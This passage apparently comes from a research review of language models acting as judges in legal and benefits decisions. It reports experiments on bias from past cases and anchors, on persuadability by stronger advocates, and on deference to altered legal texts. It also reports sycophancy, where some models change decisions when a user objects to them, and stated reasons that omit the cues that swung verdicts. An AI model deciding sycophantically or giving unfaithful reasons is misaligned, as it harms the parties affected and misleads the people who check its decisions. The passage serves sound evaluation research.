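| Refused | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without past cases, DeepSeek's approval rate was 55.1%. Changing the past cases' recorded outcomes from refused to approved raised the rate by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7 (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). When no outcomes were shown, however, past cases with stronger facts lowered the rate by 26.2 points compared with weaker ones (interval 12.8 to 40.0).

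GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects in another 2,730 decisions on the same requests, at 32.7 points for outcomes and 21.0 points for facts. On 34 requests under invented policies, changing the outcomes raised approvals by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers did not measure the effect of facts on Haiku.

The approval rate in the table is highest when the shop has approved weaker requests and lowest when it has refused stronger ones. This looks like sound reasoning, because fairness favours approving a request if weaker ones passed, and a request should presumably fail if stronger ones did. But the past decisions in both combinations broke the policy, and the prompt's instructions were to apply the written criteria, so an official who noticed the earlier mistakes would have no duty to repeat them.

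A system with accurate records would contain only past cases whose outcome matched what the case deserved. DeepSeek became stricter even when shown only such cases. Compared with a prompt containing no past cases, its approval rate fell by 11 points when the past cases were correct approvals and by 26 points when they were correct refusals.

### Why stronger applicants make a request look weaker

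Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of facts. The model may use the stronger cases as a guide to what a successful request contains and identify what the new one lacks. Or strong cases may raise the model's standard, as a good essay can make the next one look worse. The first is a reasonable way to use past cases, although the model may penalize a request for lacking something the rules do not require.

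Stronger past cases clearly lowered approvals even for requests that people would approve, so the effect was not just a correction of overgenerous decisions. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policies alone. Approvals fell by 24.6 points where these people favoured approval and by 23.3 points where they favoured refusal. With about 20 requests in each group, a true difference of 20 points between the two drops, in either direction, would be easy to miss.

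The outcomes of past cases affect decisions much more when those cases closely resemble the new one. When the researchers replaced the near-copies with cases written for a different request under the same policy, changing the outcomes moved approvals by 9.0 points instead of 42.7. The effect of the facts fell only from 29.0 points to 22.3. Recorded outcomes may therefore have a large effect in a benefits office with thousands of nearly identical files, while the facts may matter more in a court with an unusual dispute.

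Past cases also matter less when the answer is plain. On requests that DeepSeek always refused without past cases, changing the past cases' outcomes had no detectable effect (−0.3 points). This fits Katz and Zamir's finding that supplied precedents changed little where a scenario already stated a clear rule. But a model that decides the same way every time may still be open to influence, which repeated runs alone would miss. Without past cases, Luna gave the same answer in all six runs on 45 of the 65 requests, yet changing the outcomes of near-copies moved its approvals on those 45 by 27.2 points.

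### Binding, persuasive or overruled

A precedent in a real file comes with a legal status. It may be binding, or only persuasive because it comes from a foreign court. A later court may have overruled or distinguished it. No experiment seems to have given a judge model the same holding under each of these descriptions. The test would be easy to build from the Reyes file. If $p$ is the share of runs in which she wins, a model that understood the descriptions should give

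$$p_{\text{binding}} > p_{\text{persuasive}} \ge p_{\text{none}} \ge p_{\text{overruled}}.$$

The overruled version should rank lowest because, in that version, a higher court has rejected the argument she relies on. If a later court has limited the precedent to parents who live with the stallholder, it should help her very little, since her mother lived in another town.

Researchers have only partly tested whether a precedent's position in the prompt matters. Yao and colleagues put the past cases in the user's message, in an earlier message from the model, or in the result of a database search. Changing the outcomes of these cases moved DeepSeek's approvals by 43.4, 46.3 and 40.8 points respectively, and the differences between these figures could be due to chance. The past cases always came before the new request, so the experiment does not show whether putting them after it would matter.

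There is more evidence on whether models notice that a court has overruled a case. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier ones, and asked which case each opinion overruled. Across 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 71%, and the other three between 1% and 33%. The models typically erred by naming only one of several overruled cases or by naming a case that the opinion merely mentioned.

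The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 correctly said yes for 75% of pairs and wrongly said no for nearly all the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes for 42% and mostly answered "unknown" otherwise. When the researchers asked instead whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly said no every time. This is weak evidence of ability, because a model that always answered no would also score 100%. Qwen3 scored 1% on the original question and 97% on the reversed one.

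These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may read long opinions better. A model could also pass this test and still give an overruled case too much weight when deciding a dispute, which nobody seems to have measured.

Models do worse when they aren't given the text of the opinion. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) asked GPT-4o to classify 500 everyday claims about the law as supported by Supreme Court case law, refuted by it, or based on an overruled case. It classified 60.0% correctly from memory and 57.4% with web search, which sometimes returned loosely related cases, so adding a search tool doesn't guarantee more accurate answers. Only 43 of the claims were based on overruled cases, so we can't infer much about that category from overall accuracy.

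A past case can also go out of date without anyone overruling it if the legislature changes the statute it applied. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of Thai legal questions, reports that most of the past decisions it examined cite law that has since changed. Among Supreme Court decisions, only those from the 2020s matched the current text more than 80% of the time.

Court systems could attach a status line to each retrieved case, such as "in force" or "overruled". An experiment on technical standards suggests models may rely on such a line more than on the documents themselves. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) asked models to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. Given only the two documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When a record wrongly listed the old standard as in force, Gemini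 caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9.

Catches also fell when the status line gave only the true statement that the record showed no replacement. Presenting the record as an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for these three models, but they also went back to flagging some still-valid standards. A court that adds a status line should therefore test the model with the line correct, wrong and missing.

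Altered legal text can mislead a model in the same way. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws repeal, extend or correct one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when given the real documents. When the researchers subtly altered the documents, for instance by changing the date a law took effect, it scored 14.0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The prompt had allowed it to disregard text that seemed misleading.

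Molfetta and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that larger models defer more to false authority. Llama 3.1 8B resisted best, at 31.8%, but the other six models all scored between 13% and 20%. The two sizes of GPT-OSS differed by only 0.3 points, and the larger Qwen3 model resisted slightly better than the smaller one. It is safer to conclude that a judge model is unlikely to catch an error in the legal material it receives, though a lawyer with an altered statute and no other copy might be misled too. Whoever runs the system therefore has to check that material first.

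### Numbers and earlier decisions as anchors

An anchor is a number or earlier decision that pulls a new decision towards it. Examples include the sentence a prosecutor requests, the sum a claimant names, and the first official's decision, which is often in the file under review. In experiments, criminal trial judges have moved their sentences towards the prosecutor's request whether or not they thought the request was relevant.

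Anchors can legitimately influence a decision. A judge may accept the reasons given for a requested amount, and in some legal systems a court cannot award more than the claimant asks for. To isolate the number's effect, a tester should change the number but keep the reasons for it the same, or use a number that clearly isn't evidence.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues took the second approach in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026). They told Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of generating text, the sum of two dice. They then asked it for a shoplifting sentence between three and nine months, 500 times for each sum. The average was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9, a difference of about nine days. They compared this with a 2006 experiment on legal professionals by Englich and colleagues, in which sentences averaged 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months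 after a 9.

One way to compare the two is to divide the change in the answer by the change in the anchor:

$$\text{pull} = \frac{\text{difference between the answers}}{\text{difference between the anchors}}.$$

A decider who ignored the dice would score 0 and one who copied them would score 1. The professionals scored about 0.42 and Jev about 0.05. The dice had a real but small effect on Jev, and its sentences did not rise steadily with the dice total but fell slightly between 2 and 4. The result comes from one shoplifting case and an unusual type of model, so it is weak evidence of how far a language model would follow a prosecutor. No experiment seems to have tested how a language model responds to changes in a prosecutor's request or a claimed sum in a file.

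The best evidence on how earlier decisions influence models comes from grading text, a different task from deciding legal cases. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted evaluations. Some prompts said the text was a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in response to these prompts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed.

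On one text the researchers studied closely, GPT-4.1 reacted about equally to previous scores of 1.0 and 3.9, so the effect may not be anchoring in the usual sense. The model may have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. That would be sensible if the score were real, and nothing in the prompt suggested it wasn't. On another text, though, higher previous scores did lead to higher new ones.

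The same researchers tested how seeing an earlier decision affects a model, using real marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. In 222 cases, an older program had chosen the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the program's answer and 11.3% when it did. If review of council decisions worked the same way, showing the reviewing model the first refusal would roughly halve the number of mistakes it corrected. Where the law requires a fresh decision, the first one shouldn't be in the prompt.

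### Hiding, balancing and deciding first

The simplest remedy for misleading outcomes is to show the model the facts of past cases without the outcomes. Yao and colleagues tested this on a database after reversing a quarter of its recorded outcomes. When the errors were random, showing the recorded outcomes moved DeepSeek's decisions 18.3 points toward the errors, compared with its decisions when the records were correct. Hiding the outcomes reduced the shift to 2.9 points. When the errors were in the cases that the search ranked highest, the shift was 40.2 points with the outcomes shown and 16.7 with them hidden.

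They also had a second model re-decide each past case and showed its answer in place of the recorded one. When the errors were in the top-ranked cases, this left a shift of 4.9 to 9.8 points, smaller than the shift left by hiding the outcomes. However, these figures come from an analysis the researchers added later. On their planned measure, which also counts the second model's own mistakes, re-deciding fell short of its target of removing 70% of the shift.

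Hiding the outcomes of past cases still lets the model see their facts, and stronger facts in those cases were enough to lower applicants' results with DeepSeek by more than 20 points. Hiding outcomes is also unsuitable for binding precedents, because the outcome is part of what a lower court has to follow.

No one seems to have tested whether balancing the set, with as many approvals as refusals, works as a remedy. When Yao and colleagues measured the effect of outcomes, all three past cases had the same outcome. Searches of their database could return a mixture, but that experiment tested the effect of wrong records. Balancing may not help, because correctly recorded approvals and correctly recorded refusals both lowered DeepSeek's approval rate in the table above. If a balanced set had an effect halfway between the two, the model would approve about 36% of requests, compared with 55% with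 no past cases, so applicants would still be worse off.

Attempts to reduce these effects have had mixed results. Letting DeepSeek reason at length cut the effect of recorded outcomes from 55.1 points to 37.5. It also cut approvals when no past cases were shown from 54% to 25%, which may account for part of the improvement. In the grading experiments, Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two prompts on one text. Telling the model to disregard earlier scores did not reduce their effect, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it. On messages that the older program had sorted correctly, however, telling the model to disregard the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy that a false label had caused.

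A court could instead ask the model for a decision before showing it the past cases. No one seems to have measured this for judge models either. If the model then answers again in the same conversation, its first answer may anchor its second. That would protect Reyes from an arbitrary set of refusals, but it could also stop a binding precedent from changing the result. Running the two prompts in separate conversations avoids this anchoring. If repeated runs favour Reyes without the past cases and the council with them, the past cases have probably decided the outcome, and a human can check whether any of them had the authority to decide it.

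## Letting advocates of different skill argue the case

A judge model also reads the parties' arguments about the facts and past cases, and the two sides rarely argue equally well. Dana Reyes might write a page herself about her mother's illness, while the council's legal department writes the reply. If the council wins, that may be because its legal position was stronger or only because its argument was better written.

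Suttle and Lillis start from a tension that human judges also face. A judge has to be open to argument, because otherwise, as Suttle puts it in Scottish Legal News' *Study*, "there would be no point in letting the parties argue their case". Hearing both sides also makes a judge more likely to get the answer right. But we appoint judges because we trust their judgment, and a judge does not exercise that judgment by simply adopting the more skilful submission.

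### Four advocates and twenty judges

Suttle and Lillis had language models write the arguments so that they could vary the advocates' skill while keeping the cases the same. They used 15 split decisions, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. They drew the American cases at random from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection and, in 2025, took the five most recent split decisions from each of the other two courts.

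The advocate models were GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seemed to differ in persuasiveness in preliminary tests. Each was prompted to make the strongest honest argument for a named party in no more than 300 words. One version of the prompt included only the facts and the central legal issue, and the other added a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. Each advocate wrote five arguments per party in each case with each version, making 300 per advocate and 1,200 in total.

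For each of 1,200 prompts, the researchers picked a case at random and drew one argument for each party, always from two different advocates. All 20 judge set-ups decided every prompt, for about 24,000 trials. Each advocate was equally likely to represent either party, so over many trials no advocate should have had the easier side more often than the others. If a judge model's decisions did not depend on the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time.

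### From win rates to a persuadability score

Suttle and Lillis define a judge model's pairwise persuadability as

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of wins for two advocates who met in $n$ trials. The score is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins. For example, when GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o met 116 times before Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, the published score fits 85 wins to 31. The difference of 54, divided by 232, is 0.233. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate, 73%.

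Four advocates make six pairs. The average score, which Suttle and Lillis call population persuadability, adds up the differences for all six and divides by twice the total number of trials:

$$p_{pop} = \frac{\sum |m_1 - m_2|}{2\,n_{pop}}.$$

Across the 20 set-ups and both versions of the advocates' prompt, the average score ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. (Some press reports, such as Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, give 71% instead of 70%, which appears in the paper's text but not in its table.) The largest gap between any two advocates, usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, so the stronger of the two won 63% to 91% of the time.

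These scores look small because their maximum is 0.5. Doubling a score gives the minimum share of cases in which exchanging the two advocates changes the winner. With a score of 0.233, for example, a party wins about 73% of the time with the stronger advocate and 27% with the weaker one, so exchanging them must change the winner in at least 46.6% of cases. Reversing the order of the arguments while keeping the same advocates changed Claude's decision in 18% of trials, so who wrote the arguments mattered far more than which came first.

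Part of each score is chance. Even a judge model that ignored the arguments would rarely produce an exact tie, and because the formula takes the size of the difference, lucky runs for one advocate don't cancel lucky runs for another. The expected score for such a model is about

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or 0.04 with the roughly 100 trials per pair in this experiment. Every average score is well above that, and Suttle and Lillis find all of them statistically significant. But the chance level matters when they divide the data into smaller groups.

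### Why a low score is ambiguous

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but that doesn't necessarily make it the most independent judge. A model can score low because it reaches its own view and keeps it, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and decides more or less at random.

Suttle and Lillis first looked for signs that a model had its own view of each case. A model that does should favour the same party over many trials, whoever argues for that party. When advocates saw only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget had a statistically significant preference in 13 of the 15 cases, and GPT-5-nano had one in 8 of the 15. Magistral Small also had a preference in 8 cases, but always for the party printed second, which suggests position bias. This check is not enough on its own, because a model that follows the better advocate will also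 have few fixed preferences. Qwen3-32B with thinking enabled had a preference in only 7 cases, the fewest of any set-up, and had one of the highest persuadability scores.

The researchers then ran one-sided trials. The judge model first decided each case from the facts and legal issue alone. They then gave it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against, with no reply from the other side. In one version, the argument came in a new prompt that did not mention the first decision. In the other, it came as the user's reply to that decision in the same conversation.

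The table shows both kinds of trial for eight set-ups. The persuadability scores come from trials in which advocates saw only the facts. The Gemini row combines two models because the researchers again had to replace Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the one-sided trials.

| Judge model | Average persuadability | Largest gap between two advocates | Changed its answer, new prompt | Changed its answer, own answer shown |
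|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro, larger budget | 0.11 | 0.17 | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 0.10 | 0.23 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 0.22 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 0.13 | 0.26 | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek chat | 0.19 | 0.40 | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 0.13 | 82% | 77% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 0.22 | 86% | 92% |
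| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.20 | 0.32 | 93% | 69% |

GPT-5-nano changed its answer in 82% of trials when it heard only one argument, so its low score clearly did not come from independence. It was easy to persuade but poor at choosing between two arguments. Magistral Small shows the same pattern. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the large commercial models' low scores do reflect independence, since these models mostly kept to their own view when they heard one side.

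The one-sided argument had no detectable effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, since 7% is below the 8% to 15% expected from repetition alone. This is good evidence that the model can resist a persuasive advocate, but it is less reassuring about whether the model is open to argument at all, as a judge also needs to be.

### Large models are less independent when both sides argue

The large models' resistance in the one-sided trials is hard to reconcile with their behaviour when both parties had advocates. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 would rule for Reyes without hearing any advocates. GPT-5.1 is equally likely to argue for her or for the council. Even if GPT-5.1 won every time it argued for the party Claude already favoured, that would account for only half of the trials. To win 73% overall, it would also have to win about 47% of the trials in which it argued against Claude's initial view and GPT-4o defended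 it.

Yet when nobody defended Claude's view, an argument from GPT-5.1 changed Claude's decision in only 11% of trials. A position therefore seems to have lost about four times as often with GPT-4o defending it as with no advocate. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, using medium reasoning, the same calculation gives a loss rate of at least 45% with GPT-4o defending and 17% with no advocate. Suttle and Lillis do not report this comparison, which assumes that GPT-5.1 represented the party each judge favoured in about half of the trials. Chance departures from an even split would be too small to explain the difference.

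One possible explanation is that the model works out the best case for Reyes itself when she submits nothing, but treats a poor submission as the best case she has. Another is that two competing submissions lead the model to compare the quality of the arguments, as a debate judge would, instead of answering the legal question. The model may also discount a submission for being one-sided when it sees only that one.

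*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of factual claims about Covid and the climate. The judge's accuracy depended less on the strength of its advisers when two models debated than when one model advised it. But those claims had known answers, so a debater on the correct side could point to facts even if it argued less well. Neither side has that advantage on a hard legal question.

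If weak arguments do harm a party, Reyes might do better to submit only the facts than to write a clumsy legal argument, and an agency that invited her to argue would make her position worse. Suttle and Lillis's data are public, so researchers could check part of this without new trials. They could group the two-sided results by the decision each model made without arguments. A new trial with only GPT-4o's argument for the favoured party would then show whether that argument does harm by itself.

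### When the model sees its own first answer

Suttle and Lillis expected models to change their answers less often when the prompt included their own earlier decision, because that decision would act as an anchor. This happened with the four GPT set-ups and the four large open-weight ones. But all four Claude set-ups changed their answers more often, by 31 to 59 percentage points, when the prompt included their first decision than when the same argument came in a new prompt.

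The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which training a model to be helpful can introduce. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found a similar effect outside law. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then an argument for a different answer. Seven accepted the different answer more often when the argument came as a user's reply than when they compared it side by side with their own. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it 65% of the time as a reply and 41% in the comparison. On average, models accepted a bare assertion that the answer should be a particular letter 85% of the time, but a full chain of reasoning only 56% of the time.

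The sycophancy explanation for Claude is plausible, but Suttle and Lillis changed two things at once. Their second prompt showed the model its earlier answer and also turned the argument into a user's objection to that answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the sycophancy benchmark that Suttle and Lillis cite, warns that when two features of a prompt change together, the measured effect reflects both. A tester could separate the two by presenting the earlier decision in a new prompt as another official's draft. If Claude still changed its answer in half the trials, the earlier decision would be the cause.

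*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that other models, playing jurors in controversial criminal cases, formed early impressions that tended to last. So a tester cannot predict from one model's results whether showing another model its own first answer will make it more or less likely to change that answer.

The format of the hearing matters a great deal, at least for Claude. If the council could reply in the same conversation to a draft decision for Reyes, it might win just by objecting. Kim and Khashabi found that showing models both positions side by side also corrected the most errors, even after subtracting the correct answers that the models abandoned. They recommend starting a new session and asking the model to evaluate both positions. That would remove the advantage of replying last, but the side with the better writer would still have an advantage.

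### Better law or better writing

A stronger advocate may win by raising a legal point that the judge model would have missed, which may improve the decision. The advocate may also win by presenting a point more skilfully than a weaker advocate would. This influence is much harder to justify, because better presentation gives the judge no new information.

To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis compared the two versions of the advocates' prompt. If GPT-4o lost because it had overlooked good arguments, a summary of the real lawyers' arguments should have helped it catch up. The average persuadability score fell in 13 of the 20 set-ups, stayed the same in one and rose in six. (The paper's text says it fell in 14.) No individual difference was statistically significant. Averaged over all 20 set-ups, the score fell from 0.137 to 0.131, so giving every advocate the same legal material barely narrowed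 the gap between them.

They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself before four judge models, giving the real arguments to only one side. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, averaging 61% of the time for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1. Only one of the eight results was significant on its own, but the consistent direction suggests that legal content has some effect, especially for a weaker advocate.

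Together, these tests suggest that most of GPT-5.1's advantage did not come from knowing which arguments the lawyers had made. It may have come from style, but it could also have come from legal skill, because an advocate given a one-paragraph summary of each side's case still has to work out which point to put first, how to answer the other side and which statute supports the argument.

If legal substance drives persuasion, the better advocate should have a greater advantage in countries whose law the models know better. Suttle and Lillis assumed that models know most about American law and least about Irish law. The average score was lower for Irish cases than for American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons (20 set-ups, each with two versions of the advocates' prompt). With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode and the real arguments supplied, it was 0.30 for American cases, 0.18 for those from England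 and Wales, and 0.06 for Irish ones.

Many of the Irish scores are so low that they may reflect no persuasion. With about 190 Irish trials divided among six pairs of advocates, a judge model that ignored the arguments would score about 0.07 on average by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget scored 0.07 and 0.06, so the Irish trials don't show that it favoured the stronger advocate.

This is weak evidence that the models responded to legal substance. All 40 comparisons used the same 15 cases, five per country. If the five American disputes happened to be more evenly balanced than the five Irish ones, advocacy would matter more in them regardless of what the models knew about American law. Differences between jurisdictions were also statistically significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons.

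### Two law graduates disagree with the models and each other

The persuadability of judge models is less worrying if they favour arguments that lawyers also consider strong. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments and choose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same party in the same case but came from different advocates.

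The two graduates made the same choice in only 100 of the 180 pairs, or 56%, when guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.116, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both graduates chose GPT-5.1 most often, in 66% and 59% of its comparisons, consistent with the judge models' results. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. One ranked Gemini 3 Pro lowest and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5.

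Suttle and Lillis reasonably infer that the judge models respond to some features that the graduates did not consider important, but this does not show that the models were wrong. The models' choices may reflect legal weaknesses in GPT-4o's arguments that the recent graduates missed, or a preference for the style of newer models. Each advocate also appeared in only 90 comparisons, so one graduate's 44% win rate for GPT-4o is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 55%.

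In this experiment, the "stronger" advocate is the one that judge models prefer. But the two graduates with legal training could barely agree on which argument was better, so there may be no shared standard for saying that the models preferred the right one.

### Number and kind of arguments

Suttle and Lillis also counted the separate points in each submission. In 15 of the 20 set-ups, the side with more points won more often, but the effect was usually small. Of the eight set-ups where it was statistically significant, five favoured more points (all four Qwen set-ups and GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning) and three favoured fewer (both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning). The submission with more points won 59% of the time before Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled and 43% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro with the smaller budget. An advocate who knew which model would decide could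 therefore add or cut points to suit it.

The counts are unreliable. When two research assistants counted the points in 50 submissions, they agreed on only one submission, because they disagreed about what counts as a separate point. The first author, Suttle, chose between their counts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the whole collection. Its counts correlated at 0.55 with the ones Suttle chose.

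They also classified arguments by type. In Reyes's case, an argument from text might be that the ordinary meaning of "reasonable excuse" includes caring for a parent. An argument from purpose might be that the rule exists to stop people from abandoning their stalls, which she had not done. A systemic argument would draw on the rest of the regulations, and an argument from precedent would draw on the appeal court's ruling about nursing a parent.

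Submissions that relied mainly on text did best, and those that relied mainly on purpose did worst. The researchers estimate that a submission with a 50% chance of winning when text was its main argument would win about 39% of the time if its main argument were purpose instead. GPT-5.1 made purpose its main argument in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other advocates, which may partly explain why it won so often.

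Suttle and Lillis warn that the causation could be reversed, because an advocate with no good argument from the text may fall back on purpose. Similarly, submissions that opened with a precedent generally did better, perhaps because a party with a precedent on its side has a stronger case. To separate the effect of argument type from that of case strength, researchers would need to assign types at random and have the same advocate write a text argument and a purpose argument for the same party. They would also need better labels, since Claude matched the human label for the main argument only half the time.

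The experiment didn't test dishonest persuasion, because the prompt told the advocates to be honest and faithful to the facts. Someone trying to exploit a judge model might invent an authority or exaggerate the strength of a weak one. Molfetta and colleagues found that the models they tested usually accepted altered legal documents, and that legal models were sensitive to superficial formatting. So the experiment probably understates how much an unscrupulous advocate could influence a judge model.

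### Does the score measure skill in argument?

An advocate's identity is an imperfect measure of the quality of its arguments. GPT-5.1, for example, may write a brilliant argument in one case and a poor one in the next. If two advocates are equally good on average, they will win about equally often, and the judge model will score near zero for that pair even if the better argument wins every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly persuasive, and that pair typically had the lowest scores. The scores therefore set a lower limit on how much the arguments affect decisions.

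An advocate's skill may also depend on which side it represents. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for a position they already hold. If GPT-5.1 already favours Reyes, it may argue her case better than the council's. Assigning sides at random averages out this effect over many trials, but it doesn't help a party whose advocate happens to disagree with its case.

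Another possible flaw is that the judge models favoured text by models from the same developer. Three of the four advocate models, or closely related models, also served as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT models gave higher scores to output from their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse such a preference with real differences in quality. Both papers concern models that grade text, so the effect may differ for models that decide legal questions.

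Judges' preference for advocates from their own model family cannot explain the main result. The largest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, which both come from OpenAI. It was widest when DeepSeek chat was the judge, and no DeepSeek model served as an advocate. GPT-5.1 won 91% of the time before that judge when the advocates had the real arguments. Favouritism could still distort contests between models from different developers, such as Claude against GPT-5.1 before a Claude judge. Researchers could check by comparing each advocate's win rate before judges from its own family with its win rate before DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral judges.

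A more serious limit is that the 1,200 prompts came from only 15 disputes. Two short written submissions also differ from a hearing, where each side can answer the other and the judge can ask questions.

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that longer proceedings don't remove the influence of advocacy. The paper simulates Chinese civil trials in five stages, including examination of evidence and debate. In tests on 30 cases, the same model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the judgments and scored them for similarity to the real ones. Strengthening the plaintiff's advocate raised the average score from 5.47 to 5.82, and strengthening the defendant's lowered it to 4.91. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clearer plaintiff helps the judge identify the claims and remedies. But if plaintiffs won most of the real cases, a stronger advocate for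 the defendant would lower the score just by winning more often. The paper does not report who won, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

### No human judges for comparison

Good lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so their results cannot show whether a 73% win rate for the stronger advocate is better or worse than what parties face now. They do not claim to know how persuadable the models should be, and say that whether the models are too persuadable is ultimately a political question about how a justice system should treat people who are less able to argue their case.

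In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people and models chose between true and false statements about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Advice from a single model arguing for one answer did not help people (51% before and 49% after). The results for models were mixed. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not statistically significant.

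This supports the old argument that hearing both sides helps people reach the right answer, but gives less reason to think it helps models. However, the models started at 85%, so they had much less room to improve. The two debaters were also equally capable, so the experiment does not show whether people are more or less likely than models to side with the better advocate. Finally, the participants were not experts in the subjects they judged, and for a court, models should be compared with judges and senior lawyers.

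That comparison would be fairly easy to make. The researchers could give judges the same case summaries and pairs of 300-word arguments by GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. If the better advocate won 60% of the time before human judges and 73% before a model, about 200 human decisions and 200 model decisions would probably be enough to detect the difference. The 61 federal judges who decided the car-accident case could have supplied the human decisions by deciding four of these short cases each.

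## Checking the model's stated reasons and its internals

If Dana Reyes wins when GPT-5.1 argues her case and loses when GPT-4o does, the judge model is responding to something in the arguments, but the flip doesn't show what that was or how it changed the result. To investigate, testers can read the reasons the judge model gives or, if they have its files, examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

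### Counting how often the reasons mention the cue

An explanation is faithful if it names what influenced the decision. To test this, researchers insert a cue, keep the cases where the winner changes, and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. Suppose Reyes loses under her own name but wins when she is renamed Clarke, and repeat runs rule out chance. If the model's reasons discuss only the six-week closure and the sick mother both times, at least one explanation is unfaithful, because only the surname differed between the files.

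*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on models that grade texts rather than decide legal cases. Each model compared two texts, picked the better one and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels and asked again. The labels stated when a text was written (1950 or 2025), its source (an expert, an ordinary person, a language model or unknown), or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Six models, all since superseded, judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories for each arrangement of labels.

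The verdict shift rate is meant to be the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. The published tables instead give a net figure in which flips in opposite directions cancel, so the true rate may be higher. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of written reasons that mention the label. It includes reasons for verdicts that never changed, so even a model that always acknowledged a label that changed its verdict would score well below 100%.

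If swapping the labels changes the verdict in 30 of 100 pairs, at least one of the two verdicts in each of those 30 pairs depended on the labels. A model that disclosed what influenced its verdicts would therefore mention the labels in at least 30 of its 200 stated reasons, or 15%. The table applies this calculation to some of the published results.

| Label and texts | Model | Net shift in verdicts | Least a candid model would mention it | Reasons that mentioned it |
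|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date, factual answers | GPT-4o | 30 points | 15% | 0% |
| Date, factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 16% | 57% |
| Date, stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 36% | 0% |
| Education, stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 65 points | 33% | 1.5% |
| Education, stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 points | 37% | 13% |
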